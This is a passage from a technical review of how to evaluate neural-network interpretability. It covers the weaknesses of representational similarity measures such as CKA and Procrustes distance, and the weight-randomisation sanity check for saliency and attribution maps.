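The matrices are 2.83 apart when compared entry by entry. $X^\top X$ has 8 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its norm is $\sqrt{68}$. Rotation doesn't change that norm, so $Y^\top Y$ has the same one. $\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2$ is also 68, so CKA is $68/(\sqrt{68}\cdot\sqrt{68})=1$. The singular values of $X^\top Y$ are 8 and 2, so the Procrustes distance is $\sqrt{10+10-20}=0$.

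| Copy of $X$ | CKA | Procrustes distance | Procrustes distance after dividing by norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Every activation doubled | 1 | 3.16 | 0 |
| Second unit doubled | 0.86 | 1.41 | 0.32 |
| Second unit set to zero | 0.97 | 1.41 | 0.46 |

Setting the second unit to zero makes the third and fourth inputs indistinguishable, and no later layer can recover the difference, though one could easily undo the doubling. Yet the doubling is the larger change by CKA, because CKA squares the variances, so a direction with 20% of the variance contributes only 4 of the 68 in the sum of squares. By Procrustes distance, computed after dividing by norms, setting the unit to zero is the larger change.

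Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds weighted combinations of units in each model that correlate as strongly as possible, and averages the correlations. Applying an invertible linear map to the activations doesn't change the score, so the doubled unit gets a perfect score. Nearest-neighbour measures list the $k$ inputs closest to each input in each model and compute how much the two lists overlap. The Jaccard version divides the number of shared neighbours by the number of distinct neighbours across both lists.

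### Tests against known differences

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, asked whether a measure responds to changes that affect behaviour and stays low for changes that don't. They deleted principal components (directions of variation) from the last layer of BERT, smallest first, until the distance from the intact layer exceeded that layer's usual distance between models trained from different seeds. CKA passed that threshold only after they had deleted 97% of the components, when the accuracy of a probe for the sentiment of film reviews had fallen from 80% to 63% (guessing gives 50%). Procrustes distance passed it after about 85% were deleted, with probe accuracy at 70%, and a weighted form of CCA after about 55%, with probe accuracy at 75%.

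The weighted CCA had the opposite fault. It gave a larger distance between the seventh layers of two models trained with different random seeds than between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same model.

Ding and colleagues then correlated each measure with differences in behaviour across many models. No measure was best on every test, though Procrustes distance was usually close to the best. When both the pretraining seed and the fine-tuning seed varied, none of the measures correlated strongly with accuracy on unusual inputs. On a numerical reasoning test, the rank correlations were between 0.03 and 0.12.

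*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) is a much larger benchmark, with 24 measures, 14 architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs. Two of its six tests check whether less similar representations go with larger differences in accuracy or in output probabilities. Three others compare groups of models trained differently: on true or random labels, with or without a shortcut that leaks the answer, or with different amounts of data augmentation (altered copies of the training examples). A good measure should rate models from the same group as more similar than models from different groups. The last test checks whether similarity falls as layers get further apart.

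The table gives results for BERT on film reviews and for the image classifier ResNet-18 on 100 classes of photographs. For every score, higher is better and 1 is perfect.

| Test | Model | CKA | Procrustes | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in accuracy (rank correlation) | BERT | −0.06 | −0.14 | 0.17 |
| | ResNet-18 | 0.36 | 0.21 | −0.11 |
| Difference in output probabilities (rank correlation) | BERT | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
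| | ResNet-18 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| True or random labels (group separation) | BERT | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| | ResNet-18 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Shortcut (group separation) | BERT | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| | ResNet-18 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Distance between layers (rank correlation) | BERT | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| | ResNet-18 | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Across all tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Jaccard similarity, which few researchers use, did best on images. The shortcut test matters most for explanations because it checks whether two models rely on different features. All three measures in the table passed it on ResNet-18, but none of the 24 measures scored above 0.64 on BERT.

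The correlations with output probabilities are too weak for any of these measures to replace a direct comparison of outputs. These correlations may understate the relationship, because the models in that test differ only in their seeds and so cover a narrow range. The benchmark also uses only the last hidden layer, so its rankings may not hold for earlier layers.

### Moving a few points

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved that moving a single input's activations can drive CKA almost to zero. Take two identical sets of activations for $n$ inputs and move one point, $\hat x$, further and further away in one of them. Then

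$$\mathrm{CKA}\;\to\;\frac{1}{n-1}\cdot\frac{\lVert\hat x\rVert^2}{\text{average of }\lVert x\rVert^2}\cdot\sqrt{D}$$

where $D$ is the effective number of dimensions, a count of the directions that hold most of the variance. With 10,000 inputs, 25 effective dimensions and a point of typical size, the limit is 0.0005. The distant point creates one direction with nearly all the variance, and CKA then depends on little else. If the next layer's weights are at right angles to that direction, the move has no effect on the output.

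Davari and colleagues moved the activations of a whole class in a small image classifier without crossing the boundaries between classes. CKA fell towards zero, even though the same linear classifier could still classify both the original and the moved activations with over 90% accuracy. Moving a single point lowered CKA as much only when the point moved much farther.

They also retrained the classifier to produce chosen CKA values between its layers while imitating its original outputs. They could make all the layers look alike, or make the table of values resemble a Christmas tree, while accuracy stayed within about half a percentage point of the original 85.9%. Individual answers can change even when accuracy is stable, so this is weaker evidence of unchanged behaviour than the theorem. In the network with uniformly high CKA, training had pushed a cluster of points from one class away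 from the rest, much as in the theorem.

High similarity scores can also be misleading. The early layers of a trained network, an untrained network and a network trained on random labels had fairly high CKA with each other, although their filters looked very different.

Davari and colleagues say they don't intend to cast doubt on CKA in general, since these transformations may never arise in many applications. But outliers also occur without manipulation. They cite earlier work that traced a well-known pattern of high CKA between the later layers of large networks to a few dominant data points, so it is worth recomputing CKA without the most extreme inputs and reporting a second measure alongside it.

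### Too few inputs, or too few units

With too few inputs, even unrelated representations look similar. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that the chance level of CKA grows with the ratio of units to inputs. For two independent sets of random Gaussian activations with $d$ units each and $n$ inputs, the paper's formula implies a CKA of roughly $d/(n+d)$. With 1,024 units, that is 0.5 for 1,024 inputs and 0.09 for 10,000. Procrustes-based scores have a similar problem. The chance overlap between sets of $k$ nearest neighbours is only $k/(n-1)$, or about 1% for ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs, and doesn't depend on the number of units.

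Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match, which inflates the score further, especially for deep models. Gröger and colleagues correct both problems by shuffling the rows of one model's activations, so that they no longer correspond to the same inputs, and recomputing the score many times. If $\tau$ is the score that only 5% of the shuffled comparisons exceed, the calibrated score is

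$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

When the reported score is a maximum over layers, each shuffle must repeat the whole search.

The correction changed a prominent earlier finding that image and language models become more alike as they become more capable. Across 204 pairs of models, calibration cut the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. Pairs with more capable language models tended to agree more on which inputs are close to each other, but there was little evidence that they agreed on the overall geometry.

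Recording only some of a layer's units causes the opposite error. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, show that the usual correction for a limited number of inputs then underestimates CKA. If both representations have $\gamma$ effective dimensions and we record $Q$ units from each, the estimate shrinks by a factor of about

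$$\frac{1}{1+(\gamma-1)/Q}$$

With 300 dimensions and 200 units, two perfectly aligned representations would score about 0.40. This mostly affects brain recordings, but also anyone who samples a model's units to save memory.

*Centered Kernel Distance* (Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2026) proves that CKA and squared Procrustes distance have no unbiased estimator. It analyses a related measure that does have one, the squared distance between the two models' centred tables of dot products. Unlike CKA, this measure depends on the overall size of the activations, so doubling them all would count as a change.

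For most comparisons of artificial networks, using more inputs is the simplest remedy. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) reports that linear CKA between image models stabilized at about 10,000 images. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) used 25,000 inputs and a corrected estimator for layers of 1,024 and 2,048 units, and shuffled pairs scored at most 0.00054.

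## How does randomising a network test an explanation method?

To test an explanation method by changing a network, we need to compare explanations as well as networks. In the best-known test of this kind, Adebayo and colleagues replace a network's learned weights with random numbers and check whether the method's explanations change.

### The attribution methods

Let $S(x)$ be the logit of the class we want to explain, and let $\odot$ mean multiplying two lists entry by entry. The last column of the table gives each method's scores for the "left" logit of the two-pixel classifier on the picture with brightnesses 0.9 and 0.4.

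| Method | How it scores the pixels | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | $\partial S/\partial x$ | (2, −2) |
| SmoothGrad | Averages the gradient over many copies of the input with slight random noise | (2, −2) |
| Guided Backpropagation | Computes the gradient backwards from the output, but sets negative values to zero at each ReLU | (2, −2) |
| Gradient times input | $x\odot\partial S/\partial x$ | (1.8, −0.8) |
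| Integrated Gradients | $(x-x')\odot\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S(x'+\alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x}\,d\alpha$, with a black image as the baseline $x'$ | (1.8, −0.8) |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) | Divides the logit among the units of the layer below in proportion to their contributions, and repeats this down to the pixels | (1.8, −0.8) |

The last three methods agree here because they are closely related. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that basic LRP is the same as gradient times input in a ReLU network without biases, and that gradient times input is a one-step approximation of Integrated Gradients.

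GradCAM needs a convolutional network, in which each filter slides across the image and produces a coarse map $A^k$ of where it responded. GradCAM takes these maps from the last convolutional layer and weights each one by its average gradient. It then adds them up and sets negative totals to zero:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big),\qquad \alpha_k=\frac1Z\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

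where $Z$ is the number of positions in a map. Guided GradCAM multiplies the result by the Guided Backpropagation map, which adds fine detail.

### Explain, randomise, explain again

The randomisation test has five steps:

1. Choose an input and a class, and compute the explanation $e$ with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the layer nearest the output with random values.
3. Compute the explanation $e_\ell$ for the same input and class with the changed network.
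4. Score the similarity of $e$ and $e_\ell$.
5. Randomise the next layer down as well, and repeat until the whole network is random.

Adebayo and colleagues call this cascading randomisation. In a second version, they randomise one layer at a time and leave the others as trained. Both versions compare scores for pixels, so neither requires matching hidden units.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tested three kinds of network. The largest was Inception v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet photographs, which was randomised in 17 blocks. The others were a small convolutional network and a plain fully connected one, each trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST). The new weights came from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.01, cut off at the extremes. A uniform distribution gave the same results.

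### Scoring the similarity of two maps

Adebayo and colleagues used four scores. Two are Spearman rank correlations, which rank the pixels in each map by attribution and correlate the ranks. One keeps the signs, so a pixel that counts against the class ranks below one that has no effect. The other takes absolute values first, so only the strength of each attribution matters.

The other two scores come from image processing. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two maps $a$ and $b$ in small windows, here 5 pixels wide:

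$$\mathrm{SSIM}=\frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b+c_1)(2\sigma_{ab}+c_2)}{(\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2+c_1)(\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+c_2)}$$

Here $\mu$ is a window's mean, $\sigma^2$ its variance and $\sigma_{ab}$ the covariance, while $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The last score is the correlation between the two maps' histograms of gradients, which record how strongly edges run in each direction within each cell of 16 × 16 pixels. The gradients here are changes in brightness across the map, not the network's gradients.

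Adebayo and colleagues measured how unrelated maps score by comparing real explanations of 50 ImageNet photographs with random noise, and noise with other noise. Every average score was below 0.01 except the one for the histograms of two noise maps, which was 0.078. A high score therefore means that two maps are alike, but the likeness may come from the photograph they both explain rather than from the network.

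### Which explanations changed?

Randomising the weights changed the plain gradient and GradCAM maps. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM maps showed no change in any of the networks, however many layers were random. Randomising one layer at a time gave similar results. Adebayo and colleagues also tested a network that estimates a child's age from a bone X-ray. Its Guided Backpropagation maps were virtually indistinguishable before and after complete randomisation.

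Integrated Gradients and gradient times input were harder to judge. The outline of a bird was still visible in their explanations after several blocks of Inception v3 had been randomised, and the similarity scores that ignored signs stayed high. But the rank correlation computed with signs fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

GradCAM passed, but that verdict evidently depends on the choice of score. On Inception v3, its SSIM scores were clustered at the top with those of the two methods that failed. GradCAM maps are coarse and smooth, which may keep their SSIM high even when the highlighted region moves.

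*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) supports the main division. In its image tests, the explanations from every method that leaves gradients unmodified during backpropagation changed when the network was randomised.

### Why Guided Backpropagation barely reacts

A network with one hidden layer and no biases shows how a method can use the weights and still produce much the same picture when they change. Let

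$$S(x)=\sum_k v_k\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_k\cdot x)$$

The gradient is the sum of $v_kw_k$ over the active units, those with $w_k\cdot x>0$. Guided Backpropagation takes the same sum but leaves out the units with negative $v_k$. Every remaining term has a positive dot product with the image $x$, whatever the weights are, so the map does too.

If the weights are random and normally distributed, the average of $w_k$ over the active units points in the direction of $x$. With enough hidden units, the Guided Backpropagation map is therefore close to a faint copy of the image. In the plain gradient, positive and negative values of $v_k$ cancel on average, leaving only noise. Adebayo and colleagues cite Nie, Zhang and Patel, who similarly concluded from a theoretical analysis that Guided Backpropagation partly recovers the input.

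Edges can also come from the architecture. Adebayo and colleagues analyse a network that slides one 3 × 3 filter $w$ over an image, applies ReLU and adds up the results. Away from the border, the gradient for a pixel is

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_{ij}}=\sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{l=-1}^{1}a_{i+k,\,j+l}\,w_{kl}$$

where $a$ is 1 for active units and 0 for the rest. In a flat region, neighbouring units are all on or all off, so every pixel gets the same gradient. At an edge, some are on and some are off, and the gradient differs from its surroundings. Even a random filter can therefore produce a map that outlines the objects in the image.

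Someone who expects a classifier to rely on the bird in an image will find an outline of the bird convincing, whatever produced it. This is why the maps are compared with the output of an edge detector. The maps from Guided Backpropagation and its variants were the most similar to that output, and they also changed least when the network was randomised.

### The dispute over sign

An earlier workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), made the broader claim that networks with random weights produced explanations similar to those of trained networks, both visually and by rank correlation. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) replied that, for Integrated Gradients on handwritten digits, this similarity came from two choices in the analysis.

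One choice was to take absolute values. Suppose we randomise the top layer of the two-pixel classifier and the weight from $h_1$ to the "left" logit changes from 2 to −1.5. The probability of "left" falls from 0.73 to 0.32, and the Integrated Gradients scores change from (1.8, −0.8) to (−1.35, 0.6), so both signs reverse. But if we take absolute values and scale the largest to 1, as people often do before drawing a map, both explanations become (1, 0.44).

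The other choice was to include pixels that must score zero. Integrated Gradients gives no attribution to a pixel with the same value as the baseline, so with a black baseline every black pixel scores zero for any network. If a share $f$ of the pixels is zero in both maps and the remaining scores are positive and unrelated, the rank correlation is about

$$\frac{3f}{3f+(1-f)^2}$$

because the zeros share the lowest ranks in both maps. This is 0.86 when half the pixels are zero and 0.98 when 80% are, which is roughly the share of black pixels in an MNIST image. Sundararajan and Taly found the same effect by simulation. The comparison with random noise could not reveal it, since noise maps have no zeros in common.

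The correlation between the original and randomised networks' attributions fell to zero when Sundararajan and Taly kept the signs, but levelled off at about 0.4 when they took absolute values and left out the black pixels. Multiplying the same image by two unrelated random vectors gives an average correlation of 0.424, so the remaining similarity came from the image rather than the weights.

They added that this does not show that Integrated Gradients is trustworthy. The full paper by Adebayo and colleagues then reported rank correlations with and without signs, and reported clear failures only for Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM.

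Both sides are partly right, because the numbers that Integrated Gradients produces do depend on the learned weights, but a heatmap of their absolute values can hide this from a person. Whether the method passes therefore depends on what its users see. The confusion has lasted. Sarpong and Commey cite the 2018 paper as evidence that Integrated Gradients passes, while *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains the predictions of an Earth-system model, describes earlier literature as marking it a poor performer. Integrated Gradients did fairly well in that paper's own test, on forecasts of Hurricane Laura and then on two sets of 50 predictions.

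### A network trained on shuffled labels

To test whether explanations depend on the relationship between images and labels, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images instead of randomising the network's weights. A picture of a 3 might then have the label 7. They trained the network until it predicted more than 95% of these labels correctly. It could do this only by memorising them, and on new images it did no better than guessing.

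The researchers then explained the same test images with a network trained on randomly assigned labels and with one trained on the true labels. If the explanations match, they can't depend on what the second network learned from the true labels. The paper gives the example of a network trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If its explanations looked the same as those from a network trained on the true diagnoses, we could learn nothing from them about how scans relate to diagnoses.

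The gradient, SmoothGrad and GradCAM maps changed substantially. The Guided Backpropagation maps looked somewhat different but still gave positive scores to most of the digit. Many scores in the Integrated Gradients and gradient times input maps changed sign, but the shape of the digit stayed clear. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake these maps for legitimate explanations.

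This test avoids the objection that an untrained network is unlike anything people would want to explain. But it requires training a second network, which is impractical when the model is expensive to train.

### Replaced layers are not a measure of changed behaviour

The 2018 paper plots the similarity of explanations against the number of randomised layers. The procedure doesn't require the network's outputs to change by any particular amount. The workshop paper reports Inception's accuracy after each step, starting from 97% on 1,000 images, but doesn't treat a small drop in accuracy as a reason to discount a step.

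Measuring how much the network changed matters most when only some of its layers are random. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) tested a method that explains why a model places two inputs close together or far apart. When the experimenters shuffled the weights of one layer at a time, the rank correlation between the explanation maps from before and after was about 0.1 for three of the six layers, but 0.92 for another. The correlation alone doesn't show whether the method missed an important change or that layer had little influence on the output.

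Reporting a flip rate or total variation on the same inputs at every step would help separate the two cases. Sundararajan and Taly came close to this by printing the sum of the Integrated Gradients scores under each map. That sum approximates the difference between the logits for the image and for a black image. It approached zero as more layers became random, so the output had clearly changed.

The problem mostly disappears at the last step of the cascade, because a completely random network retains nothing from training. The strongest evidence against Guided Backpropagation comes from this step.

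### Failing and passing

If a method's maps stay the same after complete randomisation, they cannot help find a fault in the model or check which features it relies on. The highlighted pixels may happen to be the ones the model uses, as can happen with an edge detector, but the map would look the same if the model used others. Adebayo and colleagues allow that such a map might provide information about the architecture, which randomisation leaves in place.

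Passing the test is much weaker evidence than failing it. Suppose a program computes the gradient correctly but then moves the scores to the wrong pixels, using the same rearrangement every time. The rank correlation between its maps before and after randomisation would be exactly the same as for the correct gradient, because applying one rearrangement to both maps doesn't change the correlation. The program would therefore pass whenever the gradient passes, yet highlight the wrong pixels in nearly every image. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) presents the test as a minimum that even the most naive method should meet.

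A test result also applies to the particular program, network and dataset tested, not to the method's formula, as Sarpong and Commey stress. Some of the failures are disputed. Binder and colleagues argue that the scores favour noisy maps, and Guided Backpropagation passes a modified test in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021).

### Use since 2018

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) write in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the randomisation test is widely used and can influence whether researchers accept or reject a method. They maintain Quantus, a software library that includes the test.

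*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), the largest recent review, covers 362 papers that proposed or modified a way of evaluating explanations, and sorts the proposals into 41 groups. The randomisation test has five papers and the shuffled-label test two, compared with 75 for tests that remove or restore the features an explanation ranks as important. Because the review left out papers that only use an existing test, these counts show that researchers have proposed few variants of the randomisation test, but not how many people run it. All the published cases the review lists for this test concern attributions, although it describes the test as adaptable to other kinds of explanation.

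Recent papers still run the randomisation test, but in different ways. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomises an image classifier from the output downwards, as in 2018. *GNN-VIEW* randomises all the weights at once and repeats this with five seeds. It also correlates each explanation with the input, which is a useful control for methods that multiply by the input. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) re-initialises ten randomly chosen layers and uses 32 images and a single seed.

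The last of these papers scores the change in an explanation as one minus the absolute value of the correlation between the two maps. Reversing every sign, as in the two-pixel example, would therefore give a score of 0, the same as no change.

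## Can the randomisation test reject good methods and pass bad ones?

People use the randomisation test to rank attribution methods as well as to reject them, rating a method higher the more its maps change. Binder and colleagues compared this ranking with the results of an occlusion test, which hides the parts of an image that a method scores highest and measures how far the model's confidence falls. The two tests gave very different rankings.

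The comparison used three image classifiers (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0) and 1,000 ImageNet photographs. For each attribution map, Binder and colleagues replaced the 30 regions with the highest average scores, one after another, with patches from a blurred copy of the photograph. The classifiers' confidence fell much faster with the maps from Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP than with those from the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. In the randomisation test, Guided Backpropagation and LRP did worse than the other three.

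Binder and colleagues attribute the conflict to the randomisation test. They argue that randomising a network's upper layers preserves much of its behaviour, so a good map should stay partly the same, and that noisy maps score well whether or not the noise is related to the model.

### What random upper layers leave in place

The network can be written as $f(x)=g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ is the lower layers, which keep their trained weights, and $g$ is the upper layers, which the test randomises. If $\phi$ does not depend on a pixel, then neither does $f$, whatever the weights in $g$. A faithful method must therefore give that pixel a score of zero both before and after randomisation.

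Binder and colleagues illustrated this with the image classifier VGG-16. They kept the trained weights up to layer 12, randomised everything above it with five different seeds, and explained three photographs with LRP. The outline of a fish, the fingers holding it, a golf ball and a flagstick stood out before and after randomisation, while the lake, the skin and the grass stayed mostly blank. An LRP map of the total activation at layer 12, which doesn't involve the random layers, had a similar pattern.

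Trained layers rarely ignore a pixel completely, so the strict argument covers few real pixels. A second argument is about strong activations. Suppose a unit in the first random layer receives two activations, 10 and 1, and multiplies each by a random weight from a normal distribution with mean zero. The weak activation can contribute more only if its weight is over ten times as large. When the strong activation's contribution is positive, this happens 3.2% of the time. More generally, if every activation in a strong group $X_L$ is at least $K$ times every activation in a weak group $X_S$, the probability is at most

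$$\frac12-\frac1\pi\arctan\!\left(\frac{K}{\sqrt{|X_S|/|X_L|}}\right)$$

With $K=10$ and nine times as many weak activations as strong ones, it is 9.3%. The parts of the image that strongly activate the trained layers therefore tend to dominate the random layers too, even though the output changes. The theorem covers only one unit, and the evidence for whole networks comes from experiments such as the one on VGG-16. The theorem also predicts where the large scores will be but not their signs, so it matters most when researchers take the scores' absolute values.

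Skip connections preserve even more. Near a given input, a network with a skip connection around the random layer behaves roughly like a sum,

$$f(x)\approx A(x;\theta_R)+B(x)$$

where only $A$ depends on the random weights $\theta_R$. This is why the logits of ResNet-34 stayed correlated in the experiment from the first section, whichever of the network's four stages contained the random layer. For a layer in the last stage, Binder and colleagues used LRP to separate the part of the explanation that came through the skip connection from the part that came through the weights. The second part changed strongly, but it was the smaller one, so the whole map hardly changed.

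Measuring the change in outputs would reveal this problem when only one layer is random. It helps less in the cascade, which starts with the final layer, where there is no skip connection. Hedström and colleagues found that accuracy on ImageNet fell to about 0.1%, no better than guessing, as soon as they randomised that layer. Any output measure would then register a large difference, although nearly all the trained layers are intact and a faithful map could still show the outlines they respond to.

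*Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) reports that, in its own cascade, the shapes of whole objects disappeared from the maps before the edges did. It attributes this to the layers that detect edges being among the last to become random.

Binder and colleagues suggested randomising from the input upwards instead, which destroys the strong activations first. When Hedström and colleagues tried this on VGG-16 and ResNet-18, the similarity scores fell faster and every method did better, including Guided Backpropagation. But the ranking of the methods changed only slightly, so the trained layers that remain during top-down randomisation explain the high similarity scores better than they explain the differences between methods.

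### Why noisy maps score well

The structural similarity index (SSIM) from the previous section depends on the covariance of the two maps. If the maps are unrelated, the covariance is zero, and SSIM is at most

$$\frac{c_2}{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+c_2}$$

With $c_2=0.0009$, the usual value for maps with a range of 1, and a variance of 0.05 in each map, the limit is 0.0009/0.1009, or about 0.009. If the covariance were 0.025, the limit would be about 0.50.

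A program that ignored the model and drew a fresh map of random numbers each time would therefore get an almost perfect score. Binder and colleagues prove similar results for the Spearman rank correlation and for the mean squared difference between normalised maps, so switching to either measure doesn't help.

Running such a program twice on an unchanged network would expose it. But this check would miss the noise-like variation in the gradients of deep ReLU networks. These gradients vary erratically enough between inputs to statistically resemble noise, but the same network and image always give the same gradient.

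Suppose half the variance in a method's maps is noise of this kind, and the other half has a correlation of 0.6 between the original and randomised networks. The maps as a whole then have a correlation of 0.3. A second method with the same underlying correlation and no noise would score 0.6 and rank lower. The score alone doesn't separate change due to noise from change due to the method's dependence on the weights.

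Smooth maps can have the opposite problem. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) tested the built-in explanations of an image classifier for medical scans. After full randomisation, the cosine similarity between the old and new maps was 0.963, which looks like a clear failure. Yet the rank correlation was negative, and the highest-scoring tenth of the patches overlapped by only 10.9%, when chance alone would give 10%. The high cosine is what we should expect from two unrelated maps whose scores are all positive and fairly even. If the scores have mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, the expected cosine is about

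$$\frac{m^2}{m^2+s^2}$$

which is 0.96 when $s$ is a fifth of $m$. The same explanations fail by one measure and pass by another.

### Can occlusion serve as the standard?

The conflict between the two tests counts against the randomisation test only if occlusion is the more reliable test. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that occlusion is imperfect, since partly blurred photographs are unlike the images a model normally receives, and different ways of hiding a region give different results.

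The second problem can be severe. *Hidden Monotonicity* (Zimmermann and Loho, 2026) compared attribution methods on VGG-16, with random maps as a control, and two scores built on the same idea disagreed about whether Integrated Gradients was better than chance. On Selectivity, which removes regions in order of importance, the random maps did better (3.570 against 4.838 for Integrated Gradients, where lower is better). On pixel flipping, which removes pixels in order of importance, Integrated Gradients did better (1.851 against 1.585 for the random maps, where higher is better).

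A map could also do well in an occlusion test without depending on the model. Most accurate classifiers rely on the main object in a photograph, and blurring its edges and texture will usually lower their confidence. A method that outlines the object for any network would therefore mark many of the pixels that matter to the trained one. This would explain how Guided Backpropagation can do well in occlusion tests and badly in randomisation tests. Its maps would show reasonably well which pixels matter to a normal classifier, but would do little to reveal that a classifier was abnormal.

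One way to check this would be to run the occlusion test on the trained network using maps computed from a random one. If those maps scored as well as the trained network's own, the good score would not be due to what the network had learned.

Binder and colleagues also object that a random network is unlike any model in use, so it is unclear what practical property the randomisation test measures. The objection is weaker for debugging, because someone looking for a fault doesn't know in advance whether the model works and needs maps that would look different if it didn't. A random network is an extreme example of a broken model, and a network trained on shuffled labels is a more realistic example.

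### Averaging the noise away

Hedström and colleagues tried to repair the test in two ways. The first reduces noise in the maps before comparing them. They make 50 copies of the input, add slight random noise to each, explain each copy, and average the maps, once with the trained network and once with the randomised one. They then compare the two averages by SSIM, as before. They also tried 1, 20 and 300 copies and found that the scores changed little beyond 50.

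If noise had been making the gradient methods look better than they were, averaging should make them look worse, and it did. SSIM rose most for methods such as the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, and hardly at all for Guided Backpropagation. The largest gap between any two methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18.

Those reductions are about a tenth, so most of the gap remains. Either noise was a small part of the problem, or averaging over noisy copies doesn't remove most of the noise. Averaging also changes what the test measures, because averaging the gradient over noisy inputs is a different explanation method, SmoothGrad. Someone who plans to show users the plain gradient would therefore be testing the wrong method. Explaining 50 copies instead of one also takes about 50 times as long.

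### Scoring entropy instead of similarity

The second repair doesn't compare the maps pixel by pixel. Hedström and colleagues sort a map's scores into 100 bins, and if $p_i$ is the share of scores in bin $i$, the map's entropy is

$$\xi=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$$

Entropy is low when most pixels have similar scores and high when the scores are spread over many values. The test result is the relative rise in entropy from the trained network's map $e$ to the map $\hat e$ of a fully randomised network:

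$$q=\frac{\xi(\hat e)-\xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

A small example has four bins. With the trained network, 85% of the pixels are in the first bin (close to zero) and 5% are in each of the others, which gives an entropy of 0.59 nats. With the random network, the shares are 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and the entropy is 1.28 nats. The result is a rise of (1.28 − 0.59)/0.59, or about 118%.

This solves the problem of the random-number program, whose maps have high entropy both before and after randomisation, so the result is close to zero. The order of the layers also no longer matters, because the network is completely random.

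Hedström and colleagues ranked ten methods, plus random maps, with both the original test and the entropy test, on VGG-16, ResNet-18 and two small networks for digits and clothing. The rankings differed considerably. In the entropy test, Guided Backpropagation ranked above the gradient methods, reversing the best-known result of 2018, but no method was best on every task. Random maps scored lower than in the original test, as they should, though in some settings LRP, GradCAM or SmoothGrad ranked slightly below them.

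The entropy test assumes that a random network should get a more complex explanation. Hedström and colleagues justify this by pointing out that a random network's output probabilities are more evenly spread. But a more even spread of outputs over classes need not produce a more even spread of attributions over values.

A random network may hardly respond to its input. *GeoXplain* (2026) explains the forecasts of Aurora, a weather model, and reports that the overall strength of the attributions fell almost to zero once the whole model was randomised. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) reports that LIME and KernelSHAP, which work by hiding groups of pixels, produced constant maps on a fully randomised ResNet-50. A constant map has an entropy of zero, so the result is −1, the worst possible, even though the explanation has changed completely.

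Entropy also ignores where the scores are. If the important pixels moved from the dog to the sofa and the mix of scores stayed the same, the result would be zero. The result is also zero in the earlier two-pixel example, where randomising the top layer reversed the sign of both Integrated Gradients scores, because each map has two scores in two different bins.

Guided Backpropagation's better ranking may partly result from the assumption. As the previous section showed, its map in a simple random network is nearly a faint copy of the image. A photograph contains many shades, so a map that changed from a few highlighted pixels into a copy of the photograph would gain entropy. The test would count that gain as a success, although copying the image is the behaviour that led Adebayo and colleagues to reject the method. Nobody seems to have checked how often this happens in practice.

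Hedström and colleagues also measured how reliable each version of the test is on a scale from 0 to 1. A reliable version should give stable results after a slight disturbance to the inputs or the model, and different results after a severe one. The mean scores over 16 combinations of task and methods were 0.61 for the original test, 0.62 for the version with averaging and 0.65 for the version with entropy. The original was never the best of the three, but many of the differences were within the margin of error. A test can also be reliable in this sense and still measure the wrong thing.

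### The result depends on the task

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld question the choice of images. An MNIST picture contains only a digit on a black background. A good explanation of a trained digit classifier highlights the digit, but a map from a random network may highlight it too, because there is nothing else to respond to. The two maps can therefore match even if the method is sensitive to the weights. Many ImageNet photographs have the same problem because they show a single object in the centre.

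They therefore designed tasks in which the trained network should ignore something that a random network would respond to. In one, they joined two small ImageNet pictures, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a ResNet-18 to name only the picture that belonged to one of five chosen classes, which it did with about 77% accuracy. The Guided Backpropagation map for the trained network highlighted only the espresso, while the map for a random network highlighted both halves.

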